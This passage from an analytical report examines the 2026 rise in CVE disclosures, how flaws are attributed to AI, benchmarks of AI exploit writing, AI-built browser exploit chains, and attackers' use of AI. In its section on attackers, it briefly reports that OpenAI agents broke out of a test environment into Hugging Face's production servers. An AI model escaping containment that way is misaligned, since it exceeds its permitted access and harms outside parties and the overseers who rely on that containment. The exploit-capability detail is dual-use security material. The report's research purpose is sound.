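| Google's "High Risk", all CVEs | 131 in January 2026 (2.6%) | 350 in August 2026 (3.3%) |
| High-severity, twenty organisations | 433 in July 2025 | 2,363 in July 2026 |
| Critical, twenty organisations | 63 in July 2025 | 703 in July 2026 |

Between 2025 and April 2026, the monthly average across the whole catalogue rose by 61% for critical CVEs and 53% for all CVEs, so the critical share hardly changed. Another 2,198 of April's records, or 35.7%, were rated high severity. However, SQ Magazine's snapshot covers only April, which came before the steepest growth.

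Google's figures extend into the summer, but they use the company's own risk ratings instead of CVSS. Its analysts rate a flaw High Risk if attackers could exploit it reliably, usually on a wide scale, with a direct effect on security and no major obstacle. Only about 3% of disclosures qualify. High Risk flaws rose by 167% between January and August, to 350 a month, while all disclosures rose by 113%. If the High Risk share had stayed at January's level, August would have had about 279 such flaws, so extra volume explains about two-thirds of the increase and a higher share explains the rest. Google points to a wider range of affected vendors and to vendors that publish many flaws at once. A single large release can noticeably change a monthly total of this size.

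The change was much larger among Poleg's twenty organisations. Their high-severity records increased more than fivefold in a year and their critical records elevenfold, while the whole catalogue's monthly total grew about two and a half times. If the high-severity totals include the critical records, the critical share doubled from 15% to 30%. If they don't, critical records rose from 13% to 23% of the two groups combined. July is unusual because it includes one of Oracle's quarterly patch releases. That was true in both years, so the comparison is fair, but a full year of data would be more convincing than two months.

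The safest conclusion is that the number of severe flaws has risen sharply. Their share rose among large vendors but changed little across the whole catalogue, at least until April.

Even if a popular claim about critical flaws is accurate, they were growing at about the same rate as flaws overall. *AI Vulnerability Finding* (Schneier, 2026) quotes the claim, from a social media post, that 3% of all critical flaws ever recorded had come to light in the previous month. The post also included a forecast that 2026 would add about 100,000 flaws and increase the all-time total by 26%, which implies about 385,000 earlier flaws. At the autumn rate of roughly 12,000 a month, the total for flaws of every severity also grows by about 3% in a month.

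### Scores that disagree

The share of vulnerabilities rated critical was falling before 2026. Trend Micro (2026) cites an analysis of NVD data by the security firm Zafran, which found that the share fell from about 13% in 2024 to 7% in 2025. Gamblin's count puts the 2025 share at 8.3%. Trend Micro expected a further fall in 2026, but the April snapshot does not support that forecast.

Part of the earlier fall may come from how organisations number and score flaws. The Linux kernel project has accumulated more than 5,800 CVEs because it assigns one to nearly every bug fix, even if nobody has demonstrated a security impact. Such records enlarge the total without adding many critical flaws. Zafran also found that the NVD had fully analysed only about 28% of 2025's new CVEs, and a flaw cannot count as critical until someone scores it. NIST reports enriching nearly 42,000 records in 2025, which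 suggests much better coverage, but that count can include older records, and enrichment may fall short of what Zafran considers full analysis.

The choice of scorer also affects the trend. Poleg uses the severity recorded by the organisation that assigned the CVE (the CNA), because the NVD rates a roughly constant number of flaws and its ratings would hide the growth. Epoch AI's *Cyber vulnerabilities*, a data explorer covering every record published since 2020, also uses the CNA's assessment where there is one. A series based on NIST's scores would have a break in April 2026, when NIST cut back its scoring.

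NIST regularly checks how closely its analysts' CVSS ratings match those of CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs), the organisations that assign CVE identifiers. NIST's *CVSS v3.1 Statistics for VulDB as of 07/08/2026* (2026) compares 40 records from VulDB, a vulnerability database that assigns many of these identifiers. Each record has eight CVSS metrics, and NIST and VulDB agreed on 227 of the 320 choices, or 70.9%. Agreement with GitHub was somewhat higher in April, at 251 of 320, or 78.4%, according to NIST's *CVSS v3.1 Statistics for GitHub, Inc. as of 04/16/2026* (2026).

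A few different choices can move a flaw into another severity band. For CVE-2026-8112, a flaw in the VulDB sample, VulDB and NIST both assumed an attack over a network by someone with a basic account. VulDB rated the effects on confidentiality, integrity and availability as low, while NIST rated all three as high because the description mentioned nothing that would limit the damage. Under the version 3.1 formula, VulDB's choices give a score of 6.3 (medium) and NIST's give 8.8 (high). In an example from the GitHub sample, NIST again chose the more severe value, rating an attack as simple where GitHub had rated it as complex. Two examples do not prove that NIST usually scores higher, but if it does, its withdrawal from routine scoring will lower the apparent severity of new flaws in any database that gives its scores priority.

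#### Two ratings for one OpenSSL flaw

CVE-2025-15467 is one of the twelve OpenSSL flaws that AISLE found for the January release. It is a memory error in code that reads a certain kind of encrypted message. OpenSSL rated it High, but NIST scored it 9.8, which is critical, and Sonatype lists the same score.

Both ratings are defensible because they are based on different criteria. OpenSSL has its own scale and reserves the top grade for flaws that affect common configurations and that attackers can probably exploit. Many programs use OpenSSL only for encrypted connections and never open messages of this kind. CVSS analysts score the reasonable worst case, which here is an attacker using the error to take control of a program that opens such messages from strangers.

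CVE-2025-15467 counts as a high-severity flaw under either rating, but as a critical one only under NIST's. Totals for critical flaws therefore depend more on who assigns the scores, which is a reason for caution about the elevenfold increase among Poleg's vendors.

### What kinds of flaws AI finds

In *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want*, Markovic (2026) reports Google's comparison of flaws that AI found with flaws that people found by other means. In *Don't Judge an AI-Discovered CVE by Its Category*, Verma (2026) reports the security firm Securin's comparison of about 185 AI-discovered CVEs with all 40,323 CVEs published in 2026 up to that point.

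| Measure | AI-discovered | Comparison group |
|---|---|---|
| Allows remote code execution (Google) | 50% | 26% |
| Low Risk (Google) | 39% | 69% |
| Medium Risk (Google) | 58% | 28% |
| Memory corruption (Securin) | 50.1% | 18.4% |
| Injection (Securin) | 4.2% | 23.0% |

In Google's data, AI-discovered flaws are rated medium more often, and low less often, than other flaws. About 97% of each group is rated low or medium, so AI-discovered flaws do not appear more likely to be rated above medium. Google's researchers think the difference mostly comes from where research programmes direct their AI systems, often at infrastructure and the boundaries between privilege levels. A person who searched only such code would probably also find a high proportion of serious flaws, so the difference does not mean that models are better than people at finding them.

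In curl, by contrast, which other AI tools had already searched, Anthropic's scanner itself rated nearly all of its November findings low.

Securin's set also has many errors in cryptographic verification, where a program accepts a signature or certificate that it should reject. Injection flaws, where a program runs an attacker's text as a command, are rare. Elsewhere in the same article, Verma gives somewhat different shares, with memory corruption at 57.7% of AI-discovered flaws and 19.0% of all CVEs, but the contrast is large in both versions.

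Much of that contrast probably comes from the choice of programs. AI companies have concentrated on browsers, operating systems and encryption libraries, which are mostly written in C and C++, languages prone to memory errors. Sanitizers also make such errors easy to confirm. The wider catalogue contains many flaws in WordPress plugins, because several security firms now assign CVE numbers to far more of them. Injection flaws are common in web software. Securin's classification counts the weaknesses listed for each CVE, so it measures what AI searches have reported so far. The mix could change if more searches targeted web applications.

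Memory corruption can often lead to remote code execution, so Google's finding and Securin's may partly describe the same tendency. Securin's sample is less than 0.5% of the CVEs in its comparison. If finders credit AI more readily for impressive flaws than for minor ones, both studies will overstate how serious AI's typical find is.

### How researchers attribute flaws to AI

CVE records have a credits field for the finder's name, and researchers who count AI-discovered flaws usually start there. When VulnCheck searched the field for "Anthropic" early in Project Glasswing, it discarded 35 records that described flaws in Anthropic's own tools, such as Claude Code, or in related software. The other 40 credited Anthropic's research team, its researcher Nicholas Carlini, or the security firm Calif in collaboration with Claude and Anthropic. Ten of the 40 came from the work with Calif, nine in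 wolfSSL and one in the web server NGINX.

Each CNA fills in the field in its own way. CIRCL's *Vulnerability Credits*, a searchable list from Luxembourg's computer incident response centre, has 38 different entries containing "OpenAI". The most common one names the company's Codex Security tool. Others name an employee, and one is a sentence of thanks from Red Hat. Two entries for the same research team differ only by a comma. An employee's name and company do not show whether that person used a model to find the vulnerability.

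Some CVE records don't mention AI's role in finding the vulnerability, so Sonatype also accepts vendors' advisories and authoritative posts about the disclosure if they explicitly mention AI. In its briefing, Sonatype counted between 60 and 65 CVEs attributed to AI by 22 April. Finders had claimed more than 3,200 other vulnerabilities that had no public record yet.

#### Flaws that the credits miss

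A search of CVE credits can miss most of the flaws found with AI. In Firefox 150, for example, Mozilla fixed 271 flaws that it attributes to Claude Mythos Preview. Sonatype lists about 40 CVE numbers for these flaws, only three of which credit Anthropic individually. A search of the CVE catalogue for Anthropic's name would therefore find about 1% of the 271.

Google's researchers note that the CVE format has no standard tag for AI. They add that cloud providers often fix AI-found flaws in their own services without requesting a CVE number, so those flaws are missing from both the total and AI's share. Individual researchers don't have to mention AI either, and many probably use it as routinely as the people who report bugs to curl do.

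#### Credits that overstate AI's part

A credit can also exaggerate what the AI did. The same wording may cover a model that searched a codebase alone and one that explained a few functions to an expert who already suspected a flaw. Companies that sell AI search tools have a commercial reason to mention them. Even an accurate credit doesn't show that the flaw would have stayed hidden without AI. An ordinary fuzzer found more than half of the flaws planted for DARPA's final, so older tools might also have found a flaw that AI discovered fully automatically.

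In public data, missing credits are probably a larger problem than misleading ones, which can affect only the small share of catalogued flaws that carry a credit.

#### VulnCheck's set of 1,061

The largest set of flaws attributed to AI-assisted discovery comes from *State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026). Garrity, who had been tracking Anthropic's disclosures since April, combined his list with one from the Berkeley Vulnerability Research Initiative, for a total of 1,061 flaws. Anthropic's 126 published CVEs made up about an eighth of the total.

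The "AI-discovered vulnerabilities" in the headline of Infosecurity Magazine's *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild, Research Shows* (2026) are flaws that someone publicly attributed to AI and that one of two groups then recorded. They are not a random sample of what AI found, because well-known companies and projects are more likely to publish a credit and to attract attention.

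Garrity's other figures imply that CNAs published about 35,000 CVEs in the first half of 2026. The 1,061 flaws equal about 3% of that number, though the share could be lower because some of them may date from before January. The 3% figure is a rough minimum for publicly acknowledged AI discovery and a poor estimate of how many flaws AI helped people find.

### The dispute over what caused the growth

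Josh Bressers of VulnCheck told The Register in November that AI-assisted searching drives "a majority of what we're seeing", as Cornelißen reports. By mid-November, CNAs had published about 56,000 more CVEs than they would have at 2025's daily rate. AI would have to account for at least 28,000 of these to explain most of the increase, but the acknowledged cases fall far short of that, and even Anthropic was credited with only 442.

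Bressers can be right only if most finders don't mention AI in the record. That is plausible, given what curl's and GNOME's maintainers say about their incoming reports. But a researcher might use AI only to write up a flaw found by hand, and such a report would not support Bressers's claim. His colleague Garrity was more sceptical in July, calling AI's impact "real but modest" and the new models overhyped relative to the evidence. The catalogue grew much faster in the following months, so their views may differ less than they seem to.

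Gamblin puts more weight on changes in reporting. In May he wrote that almost all of the excess over the forecast came from two organisations that had greatly increased their output, and that software had not suddenly become less secure. At the CVE Program's forum in July, he argued that the catalogue now included flaws that would once have gone unrecorded, because there were more CNAs. He objected to words such as "tsunami" because they push managers and vendors into unproductive reactions.

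Reporting changes have driven increases before. In YesWeHack's *CVE surge*, Gamblin attributed an earlier record year almost entirely to the five busiest CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs), and named VulDB, GitHub and the Linux kernel project as examples of organisations that assign CVE numbers to flaws in open-source software. Major software vendors had previously dominated the list of busiest CNAs. Such a change can add thousands of CVEs a year even if nobody finds more flaws.

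FIRST's mid-year update, which Gamblin wrote with Eireann Leverett, attributes the rise to both AI-assisted discovery and structural changes in reporting, according to APNIC's summary.

Ben Edwards, who works with Gamblin at Empirical Security, looked for AI's effect in the publication rates of individual CNAs. He told the forum that he saw signs of recent growth but warned against drawing conclusions from anecdotes. He also pointed out that people must review and coordinate each finding before it becomes a CVE. Published CVEs could therefore grow more slowly than discoveries, and a CNA that hired more reviewers could publish more CVEs without an increase in discoveries.

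Part of the disagreement arises because Gamblin's analysis identifies which organisations publish the extra CVEs, while Bressers is talking about how people find the flaws. GitHub's growth could fit both accounts. Trend Micro reports that GitHub's volume of security advisories rose by about 449% in a year, and attributes this to changes in reporting. But private reports to projects on GitHub also rose more than fivefold over the first months of 2026. If AI helped to produce many of those reports, flaws found with AI are reaching the catalogue through GitHub, and GitHub's growth should not be counted as a rival explanation.

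Gamblin's May analysis covers the months up to April, when the total was close to FIRST's published median, so it cannot explain the much larger increase that followed. The catalogue grew by about 20% between 2024 and 2025, and the same growth in 2026 would have given about 58,000 CVEs, roughly half the number now likely. The spread of CNAs was already contributing to the earlier growth, so it would have had to accelerate suddenly in the spring to account for the difference. Capable AI models did spread at that time, and maintainers of several unrelated projects noticed the effect on their reports. AI is therefore the more likely main cause of the growth since April, although nobody has measured its share.

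Trend Micro mentions two other causes: old flaws that have only now received CVE numbers, and growth in the amount of software, including code written by AI. AI products account for little of the total. Google counted just over 1,500 flaws in AI-related software in the first eight months of 2026, about 2% of the CVEs CISA had counted by late September. Google's count excludes flaws in ordinary programs that developers wrote with AI's help, and those could make up a larger share.

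### Evidence that would separate the causes

The most direct test of Gamblin's explanation would follow a fixed group of CNAs whose rules for assigning numbers have not changed, so that new CNAs could not affect the result. Poleg's data comes close, since it covers the same twenty organisations in both years, and their high-severity records still increased fivefold. But the group includes GitHub and Red Hat, which assign CVEs to flaws in other people's software, so some of the growth may come from projects that previously requested none. A count that excluded GitHub and Red Hat and covered flaws of every severity would be more informative.

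The age of the flaws would help distinguish better searching from an increase in faulty new code. AI searches of established software should uncover many flaws that are years old, like some of those in OpenSSL. If hastily written new code were the main cause, more of the flaws would be months old. CVE records do not reliably include a flaw's age. Epoch AI warns that the dates in its explorer are publication dates, and even a discovery date would not show when the flaw was introduced. Researchers would have to trace each flaw through its project's history, as curl's maintainers already do for flaws in curl.

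Tracing CVEs to their discovery would also show which ones come from a backlog of older bugs. If a maintainer fixed a bug in 2023 and a CNA assigned it a CVE number in 2026, AI had no part in finding it, though it may have helped prepare the CVE record.

Comparing organisations with and without early access to the strongest models could also help show whether AI caused the growth. If it did, CVEs from Anthropic's Glasswing partners, who had early access to Mythos Preview, should have risen before those of similar organisations outside the programme. VulnCheck reports an increase of more than 170% at the Apache Software Foundation, which took part. But one organisation without a comparison group is weak evidence. Anthropic also gave the foundation $1.5 million to help its maintainers respond, and more labour could have raised the number of published CVEs even with the same models. Partners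 also tend to be large companies that already invest heavily in security, so the comparison group would need to be chosen carefully.

For new flaws, a standard field in the CVE record would be simpler than any of these reconstructions. It would need separate entries for whether AI was used to find the flaw, confirm it and write the report, because a single "AI used" box would soon be ticked on nearly every record. The CVE Program's *Frontier AI Researcher CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) Pilot* could supply some of the missing data by letting leading AI companies assign CVE numbers to flaws they discover. Each record lists the CNA that assigned its number, so those companies' own finds would be easy to count. The pilot would not identify flaws found by the many outside researchers who use those companies' models.

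## How AI is used to exploit flaws, and what attackers have done

Attackers never use most catalogued flaws. Turning a flaw into a working exploit has long been specialist work, but AI models can now do much of it in controlled tests. There is less evidence about real attackers, and the statistics on exploited flaws measure several different things.

### Why exploiting a flaw is harder than finding it

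Someone who finds a memory-safety flaw usually has an input that crashes the program. That is enough for a bug report but of little use to an attacker. To run their own code, attackers have to keep the program going past the error and make it do something specific, and the flaw may let them influence only a few bytes. *ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) explains that this takes precise reasoning about how the program arranges its memory while it runs, and that reading the source code is not enough.

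Software makers assume that flaws exist, and have also spent decades adding defences that make them harder to exploit. Address randomisation moves a program's code and data to unpredictable places in memory, so an attacker does not know where they are. A sandbox restricts what a program can reach on the rest of the machine. Chrome runs the code of web pages inside two sandboxes, one within the other, so an attacker needs several flaws that work together. Researchers call such a combination an exploit chain, and a "full chain" gets from a web page to the computer.

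Rapid7, a security firm, notes that an attack also depends on whether outsiders can reach the faulty code, how the owner has configured the software and whether the attacker must log in first. Web applications are often easier to exploit. *ExploitBench* (2026), which introduces a test of exploit writing, calls an attack on one "essentially a single-step outcome", since the attacker either gets the data or doesn't.

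Attackers can find a flaw much more easily by comparing a published patch with the old code, and researchers sometimes release a demonstration too. The attacker still has to write the exploit, but no longer has to search millions of lines for a flaw that may not exist. Fixes can also be slow to take effect. Even Chrome, which updates itself, keeps running the old code until someone restarts it, and other programs include their own copies of Chrome's code that can be months out of date.

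### Benchmarks of exploit writing

Wang and colleagues, mostly at universities but some at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, tested seven models on 898 known flaws in real software. Of these, 520 were in ordinary programs such as FFmpeg and OpenSSL, 185 in V8 (Chrome's JavaScript engine) and 193 in the Linux kernel. For each flaw, the model received the source code, a description and an input that triggered the flaw, but not the patch. It then had two hours to exploit the flaw to run unauthorized code. Each test machine held a secret that only such code could read, and a second AI system checked that the model had used the intended flaw.

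The researchers first switched off standard defences such as address randomisation. They then repeated the successful tasks with the defences on.

| Model | Working exploits, defences off | Working exploits, defences on | Average cost per task, defences off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 157 (17.5%) | 45 | – |
| GPT-5.5 | 120 (13.4%) | 21 | $34.55 |
| GPT-5.4 | 54 (6.0%) | 3 | $25.43 |
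| Claude Opus 4.6 | 15 (1.7%) | 0 | $21.76 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 12 (1.3%) | 0 | $9.02 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 7 (0.8%) | 0 | $3.40 |
| GLM-5.1 | 4 (0.4%) | 0 | $6.39 |

The defences stopped about four-fifths of the exploits overall. They were least effective against the strongest model, Mythos Preview: 45 of its 157 exploits still worked, compared with 3 of GPT-5.4's 54. Including failed attempts, GPT-5.5 cost about $260 per working exploit, and its successful attempts took 50 minutes on average. Both figures are for software without its usual protection, so an attacker would normally have to spend more.

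Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored low partly because they often decided early that a flaw was not exploitable and stopped. This is also why Opus 4.7 cost so little to run. The time limit held back the strongest models. When the researchers extended it to six hours, Mythos Preview was still producing new exploits at the end, while Opus 4.6 made almost no progress after the first 30 minutes. Across all the runs, 239 of the 898 flaws were exploited by at least one model, and nobody knows how many of the rest are exploitable.

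The success counts also leave out attacks that worked through a different flaw from the one the model was given. Mythos Preview ran forbidden code on 226 tasks but used a different flaw in 69 of them, and GPT-5.5 did so on 210 tasks but used a different flaw in 90. Usually the model had found a more useful flaw nearby. The AI judges that determined which flaw was used were fairly reliable. On 58 runs labelled by two human experts, one judge matched their labels every time and the other matched 56 times, accepting two exploits it should have rejected. Only the less accurate judge assessed Mythos Preview, so that model's count of 157 successes may be slightly too high.

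A model in this test starts with an input that already triggers the flaw, as an attacker would after someone published a demonstration. The success rates therefore apply best to n-days and give little idea of how often a model could build a working attack from scratch. The researchers also ran the models without the companies' safety filters. With OpenAI's normal filters on, GPT-5.5 made no progress on any task under the standard instructions.

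ExploitBench uses 41 flaws in V8 and scores each attempt in stages, from triggering the bug to running arbitrary code. Infosecurity Magazine's *Infosecurity Europe* reports that Mythos Preview reached the top stage on 21 flaws and GPT-5.5 on two. The gap looks far wider than in the first test, where they exploited 38 and 27 of the V8 flaws. Much of the difference probably comes from the defences, since ExploitBench requires the model to defeat address randomisation. When Wang and colleagues switched the defences on in the first test, the V8 counts fell to 17 and 3. Mythos Preview also received occasional human hints in the ExploitBench runs, which may have helped.

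Government testers found a much smaller gap between the two models. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has a set of 95 short tasks that include exploitation, reverse engineering and cryptography. On the expert-level tasks, GPT-5.5 passed 71.4% on average, Mythos Preview 68.6%, GPT-5.4 52.4% and Opus 4.7 48.6%, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. The tasks are self-contained, and AISI says they cover only some of the skills a real attack requires. Opus 4.7 passed almost half of the expert-level tasks but exploited fewer than 1% of the real flaws in Wang and colleagues' test, so a good score on short exercises doesn't reliably predict how well a model can write exploits.

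AISI also estimates how long each task would take a human expert and tracks the longest tasks that models can complete. The length of those tasks has been doubling every few months, and the doubling has sped up. The institute timed experts on just over a third of the tasks and relied on estimates for the rest, so the trend is more reliable than any single length.

Attackers can run open-weight models, which anyone can download, without a company's filters. In AISI's comparison, DeepSeek's V4-Pro performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.5, which had come out five months earlier. In 2025, open models lagged by six to ten months. AISI cautions that the result does not predict how soon open models will match the recent gains of Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5.

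### Exploit chains in browsers

Within a few months, several teams tried using AI to exploit browser flaws, and their attempts show how quickly the work has changed. Early in 2026, Anthropic had Claude write an exploit for a single Firefox flaw. The exploit worked only in a test environment without some of the browser's protections, and Claude could not yet build a full exploit chain.

In April, Mohan Pedhapati of the security firm Hacktron used Claude Opus to build an exploit chain against an outdated copy of Chrome's code inside the chat program Discord. According to VPNCentral's *Researcher says Claude Opus helped build a working Chrome exploit chain*, the work took about a week, including about 20 hours of his guidance, and cost $2,283. Three months later, he ran a similar test on a recent version of Chrome. He reports in *Watching GPT-5.6 Write a Chrome Exploit* that OpenAI's GPT-5.6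 Sol Ultra took over the part of Chrome that displays web pages, with only limited nudges from him. The two other models he tried did not finish.

*Journey to Root, Episode I* describes five Chrome flaws that Calif's researchers chained together over three months of part-time work, using Gemini, Claude and Codex for most of the work. They had a reliable exploit by early June, and Google paid them $117,000 in rewards.

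#### XBOW's six-day chain

Between 2 and 7 August, XBOW's researchers and AI agents running GPT-5.6 Sol combined three Chrome flaws into a full exploit chain, which ran code on a Windows computer as soon as the user loaded a web page (Dolan-Gavitt, 2026, *Zero to Calc in Six Days*). The agents' usage cost roughly $40,000. Google paid $250,000 for the chain, the most it offers for a single report. It has fixed all three flaws, and XBOW says nobody used them against Chrome's users.

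The researchers ran several searches in parallel, each with a narrow goal such as finding a way out of one of the sandboxes, rather than asking one agent for a finished exploit. Agents read source code, tested ideas and wrote the first versions of each stage. People chose the targets, supplied background, challenged the agents' results and decided which pieces to join. They also prepared replacements for parts of the chain. According to The Hacker News' *Researchers Used a Public OpenAI Model to Build a $250,000 Chrome Full-Chain* (2026), one version nearly failed because Google already knew about one of the flaws it used, and XBOW swapped in another.

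The last sprint took six days, but the company had been preparing since January, and its first full chain took two months. Lessons from that chain presumably made the next one faster. Dolan-Gavitt estimates that before language models, a team of four would have needed six to nine months. This is one expert's judgement, without a controlled comparison, but the reduction in labour would be large even if the estimate were far off. The $40,000 excludes salaries and spending in the earlier months.

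When OpenAI tested GPT-5.6 Sol on Chrome's and Firefox's code, the model found bugs and some building blocks of an exploit, but it did not produce a working full exploit chain by itself. XBOW's experts, who had a large budget, used the same model to produce one in a week. The experts' direction may not explain the whole difference, because OpenAI's test conditions may have been less generous in other ways.

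Techzine's *GPT-5.6 Sol discovered a wp2shell exploit in ten hours* reports that the security firm Searchlight Cyber used GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra to examine WordPress's source code. In just over ten hours, and for about $25, the model found a flaw and exploited it to achieve remote code execution.

#### Anthropic's five chains

By October, a model may have needed much less direction. *Discovering and exploiting vulnerabilities in critical, real-world software with Claude* (2026), by Anthropic's Frontier Red Team, describes five attacks that an unreleased research model built in the laboratory. The Chrome attack combined four flaws to run code outside the sandbox on a standard Mac after a single page visit.

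The other attacks each depend on particular conditions, according to The Hacker News' *Anthropic's Unreleased AI Model Chains Flaws Into Working Chrome, Safari, Windows* (2026). In Safari, a malicious page could read data from other sites where the visitor was signed in. The Android attack copied photos from a locked phone, but the attacker needed physical access to it. On Windows, the model could crash servers that answer requests over HTTP/3, a recent web protocol, and keep them down by repeating the attack. The Linux attack gave a stranger full control of a server over the network if the server accepted connections through an extension called multipath TCP.

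Anthropic reported every flaw to the software's maker before publishing. It says it has also reported 62 high-severity flaws in Chrome that Google has since fixed, 13 of which allowed a sandbox escape. Google and Apple credit Anthropic and Claude for specific fixes, so outsiders can confirm part of this, but they cannot check how much of each attack the model built alone. Anthropic says the work needed "little human involvement" after the first instructions, but it does not say what people did at each step. Its account is plausible given what GPT-5.6 Sol had done with XBOW's guidance two months before, but it remains the only evidence for that degree of independence.

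### What attackers have done with AI

Ferreira (2026) reports in *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and unreleased AI models break out of testing environment* that in July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and into the production servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Evidence about human attackers is mostly indirect, because they do not publish their methods.

#### The login bypass of May 2026

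Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker*, published on 11 May 2026, describes the best-documented criminal case. Several well-known criminal groups were planning a mass attack on a popular open-source tool that administrators use to manage systems through a web browser. Google's researchers examined the groups' code and found an exploit for a flaw that the tool's maker did not know about. The exploit bypassed two-factor authentication, which requires a second check after the password, often a code on a phone. Attackers still needed a valid username and password to use it.

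Google has "high confidence" that the criminals used an AI model to find the flaw and write the exploit. It bases this on the script, which was full of tutorial-style explanations, had detailed help menus and followed a textbook format typical of model output. The script also included a CVSS score that a model had apparently made up. Criminals have little reason to rate their own exploit, and a flaw unknown to the software's maker would have had no official score to copy.

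These signs are good evidence that a model wrote the script, but weaker evidence that a model found the flaw, since a person could have found it and asked a model only for the code. Google points out that the flaw was a logic error, in which the developer had written an exception that contradicted the login rule. Language models are better than fuzzers at noticing such contradictions, but a human reviewer could have noticed this one too. Google does not believe the criminals used its Gemini model, so it presumably has no record of prompts that could show whether a model found the flaw.

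The exploit appears to have harmed nobody. Google's report says that discovering it "may have prevented its use", and SiliconANGLE's *Google says criminals used AI to build a working zero-day exploit* (2026) says that the criminals' mistakes in implementing it probably also hindered its use. Google told the software's maker, which has issued a patch. SiliconANGLE calls this the first confirmed case of its kind, but Google says only that it is the first zero-day exploit it *believes* an attacker developed with AI.

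#### State-backed groups

The same report describes groups that Google links to China and North Korea. One, which Google tracks as UNC2814, posed as security professionals and asked Gemini to help look for remotely exploitable flaws in the software of TP-Link routers and other devices. APT45, a North Korean group, sent thousands of repetitive prompts to analyse published CVEs and check demonstration exploits. Google thinks this gave the group a larger stock of exploits than it could have built without AI. Other attackers experimented with a collection of more than 85,000 past flaws from a Chinese bug bounty platform, which they could give a model as background.

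Google also saw a suspected Chinese group use AI agents to look for weaknesses at a Japanese technology firm and an East Asian cybersecurity company. The report describes no case among these in which attackers found a new flaw with AI and then used it successfully. APT45 came closest to a practical result, with its work on CVEs that were already published.

The public cases are a minimum. Google has the clearest view of activity on its own products, but an attacker who runs an open-weight model on private machines leaves no prompts for anyone to review. A tidier script would not have given the login bypass away. Recorded Future (2026), a firm that tracks security threats, sees a modest role for AI so far. It found that AI-enabled attacks became more visible in the first half of the year but mostly added to established methods.

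#### Attacks on published flaws

In September, Google reported that exploitation grew during 2026 mainly because attackers were quick to exploit serious flaws that were already public, not because of "a flood of new zero-days". Its researchers suggest that attackers may find it easier to have AI compare software versions and read patches, advisories and demonstrations than to search for unknown flaws. The benchmarks above make this a reasonable suggestion, because a model that starts with a known flaw doesn't have to find one.

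Greig describes Google's main example, a flaw in BeyondTrust's software numbered CVE-2026-1731. Hacktron's AI agent found it without human direction, and it became public in February. Google saw one group of attackers exploiting it within four days, and five more by the end of a week. They stole data, gained more control of the machines they had entered and installed programs that mine cryptocurrency. The case shows that attackers can exploit a flaw found by a defender's AI once it is public. Google does not say whether any of the six groups used AI, but the flaw would count as an exploited AI-discovered flaw even if none did.

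### How many flaws attackers exploit

Four published counts give different impressions of how fast exploitation is growing. Garrity's figures for VulnCheck cover the first half of 2026, and VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 2026* (2026) gives the total for 2025. Google's figures come from its September report. Rapid7 (2026) covers only new flaws with a CVSS score of 7.0 or more.

| Source | What it counts | Earlier period | Later period |
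|---|---|---|---|
| VulnCheck | Flaws of any age first seen exploited in the period | 884 in 2025 | 495 in January–June 2026 |
| VulnCheck | Flaws exploited within 31 days of publication | 194 in January–June 2025 | About 200 in January–June 2026 |
| Google | Flaws both disclosed and exploited in the period | 127 in 2025 | 141 in January–August 2026 |
| Rapid7 | New high-severity flaws with confirmed exploitation | 71 in 2024 | 146 in 2025 |

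VulnCheck's totals are much larger than Google's, mainly because they include old flaws. VulnCheck would count a 2021 flaw that attackers first used in March 2026, but Google would not. VulnCheck also draws on more sources. In the first half of 2026, 79 organisations were each the first to report at least one exploited flaw, and many of these flaws were in WordPress plugins. A third of the 495 flaws were in content management systems, which include WordPress. CISA's catalogue is also narrow by comparison. Attackers used 61 of the 495 flaws against decoy machines that VulnCheck runs, and CISA had listed only 12 of those.

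The 495 exploited flaws were 10% more than in the previous six months, while the number of new CVEs rose by 45%. If exploited flaws had also risen by 45%, there would have been about 650. Their share of new CVEs fell to 1.4%. VulnCheck's *The 1H 2026 State of Exploitation Report* puts the share at 1.9% a year earlier, and it peaked at 2.7% in late 2023.

About 45 more flaws came under attack than in the previous half-year, even though the ratio fell. The increase would be larger if the ratio held steady. At 1.4%, growth from 50,000 new flaws a year to 100,000 would double the number of exploited flaws from 700 to 1,400. Defenders' work depends on that number rather than the ratio, and they also have to pick the exploited flaws out of a much longer list.

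Google's count rose faster. It recorded 141 exploited flaws in eight months, or about 17.6 a month, up two-thirds from 10.6 a month in 2025, when it recorded 127. Their share of all disclosures still seems to have fallen, from about 0.26% of the CVEs published in 2025 to about 0.2% of the 67,000 that CISA had counted by late September. By both companies' figures, attackers are exploiting more flaws, but the number of published CVEs is growing even faster.

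Different definitions do not fully explain why the two companies' figures differ. VulnCheck's closest measure to Google's, the number of flaws exploited within a month of publication, barely changed. One likely reason for the remaining difference is that Google's period includes July and August, when many more flaws were published than in the spring. Google may also have looked harder or tracked different attackers. Monthly figures from both companies would show which of these matters most.

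Rapid7's count doubled in 2025, before Project Glasswing or OpenAI's and Microsoft's programmes existed, so the recent wave of AI-discovered flaws cannot have caused that increase. Whatever caused it may still be contributing in 2026.

#### The 14 exploited flaws attributed to AI

Attackers had exploited 14, or 1.3%, of the 1,061 flaws that two groups of researchers had attributed to AI from public credits. The 14 included flaws in Microsoft Windows, Linux, BeyondTrust's products and Ghost, a publishing system. Only one was among Anthropic's 126 published CVEs. Garrity notes that 1.3% is close to the rate for all flaws and concludes that AI-discovered flaws are not inherently more likely to be exploited.

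The two rates are not quite comparable. The 1.3% is the share of one set of flaws that attackers had used by the time of the report. The 1.4% for all flaws is the number of newly exploited flaws, including those from earlier years, divided by the number of CVEs published in those six months. Of the roughly 35,000 flaws published in the first half of 2026, attackers used about 200 (0.6%) within 31 days. They used others later in the period, so the comparable rate for all flaws is between 0.6% and 1.4%.

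Flaws attributed to AI may have been somewhat more likely to be attacked than other flaws of the same age, but fourteen cases are too few to tell. With so few, the underlying rate could be anywhere between about 0.7% and 2.2%. Public credits are also more common for flaws in well-known software, which attackers target more often. Garrity's conclusion is reasonable if it means that the data shows no special danger, but the data cannot rule out a moderate one.

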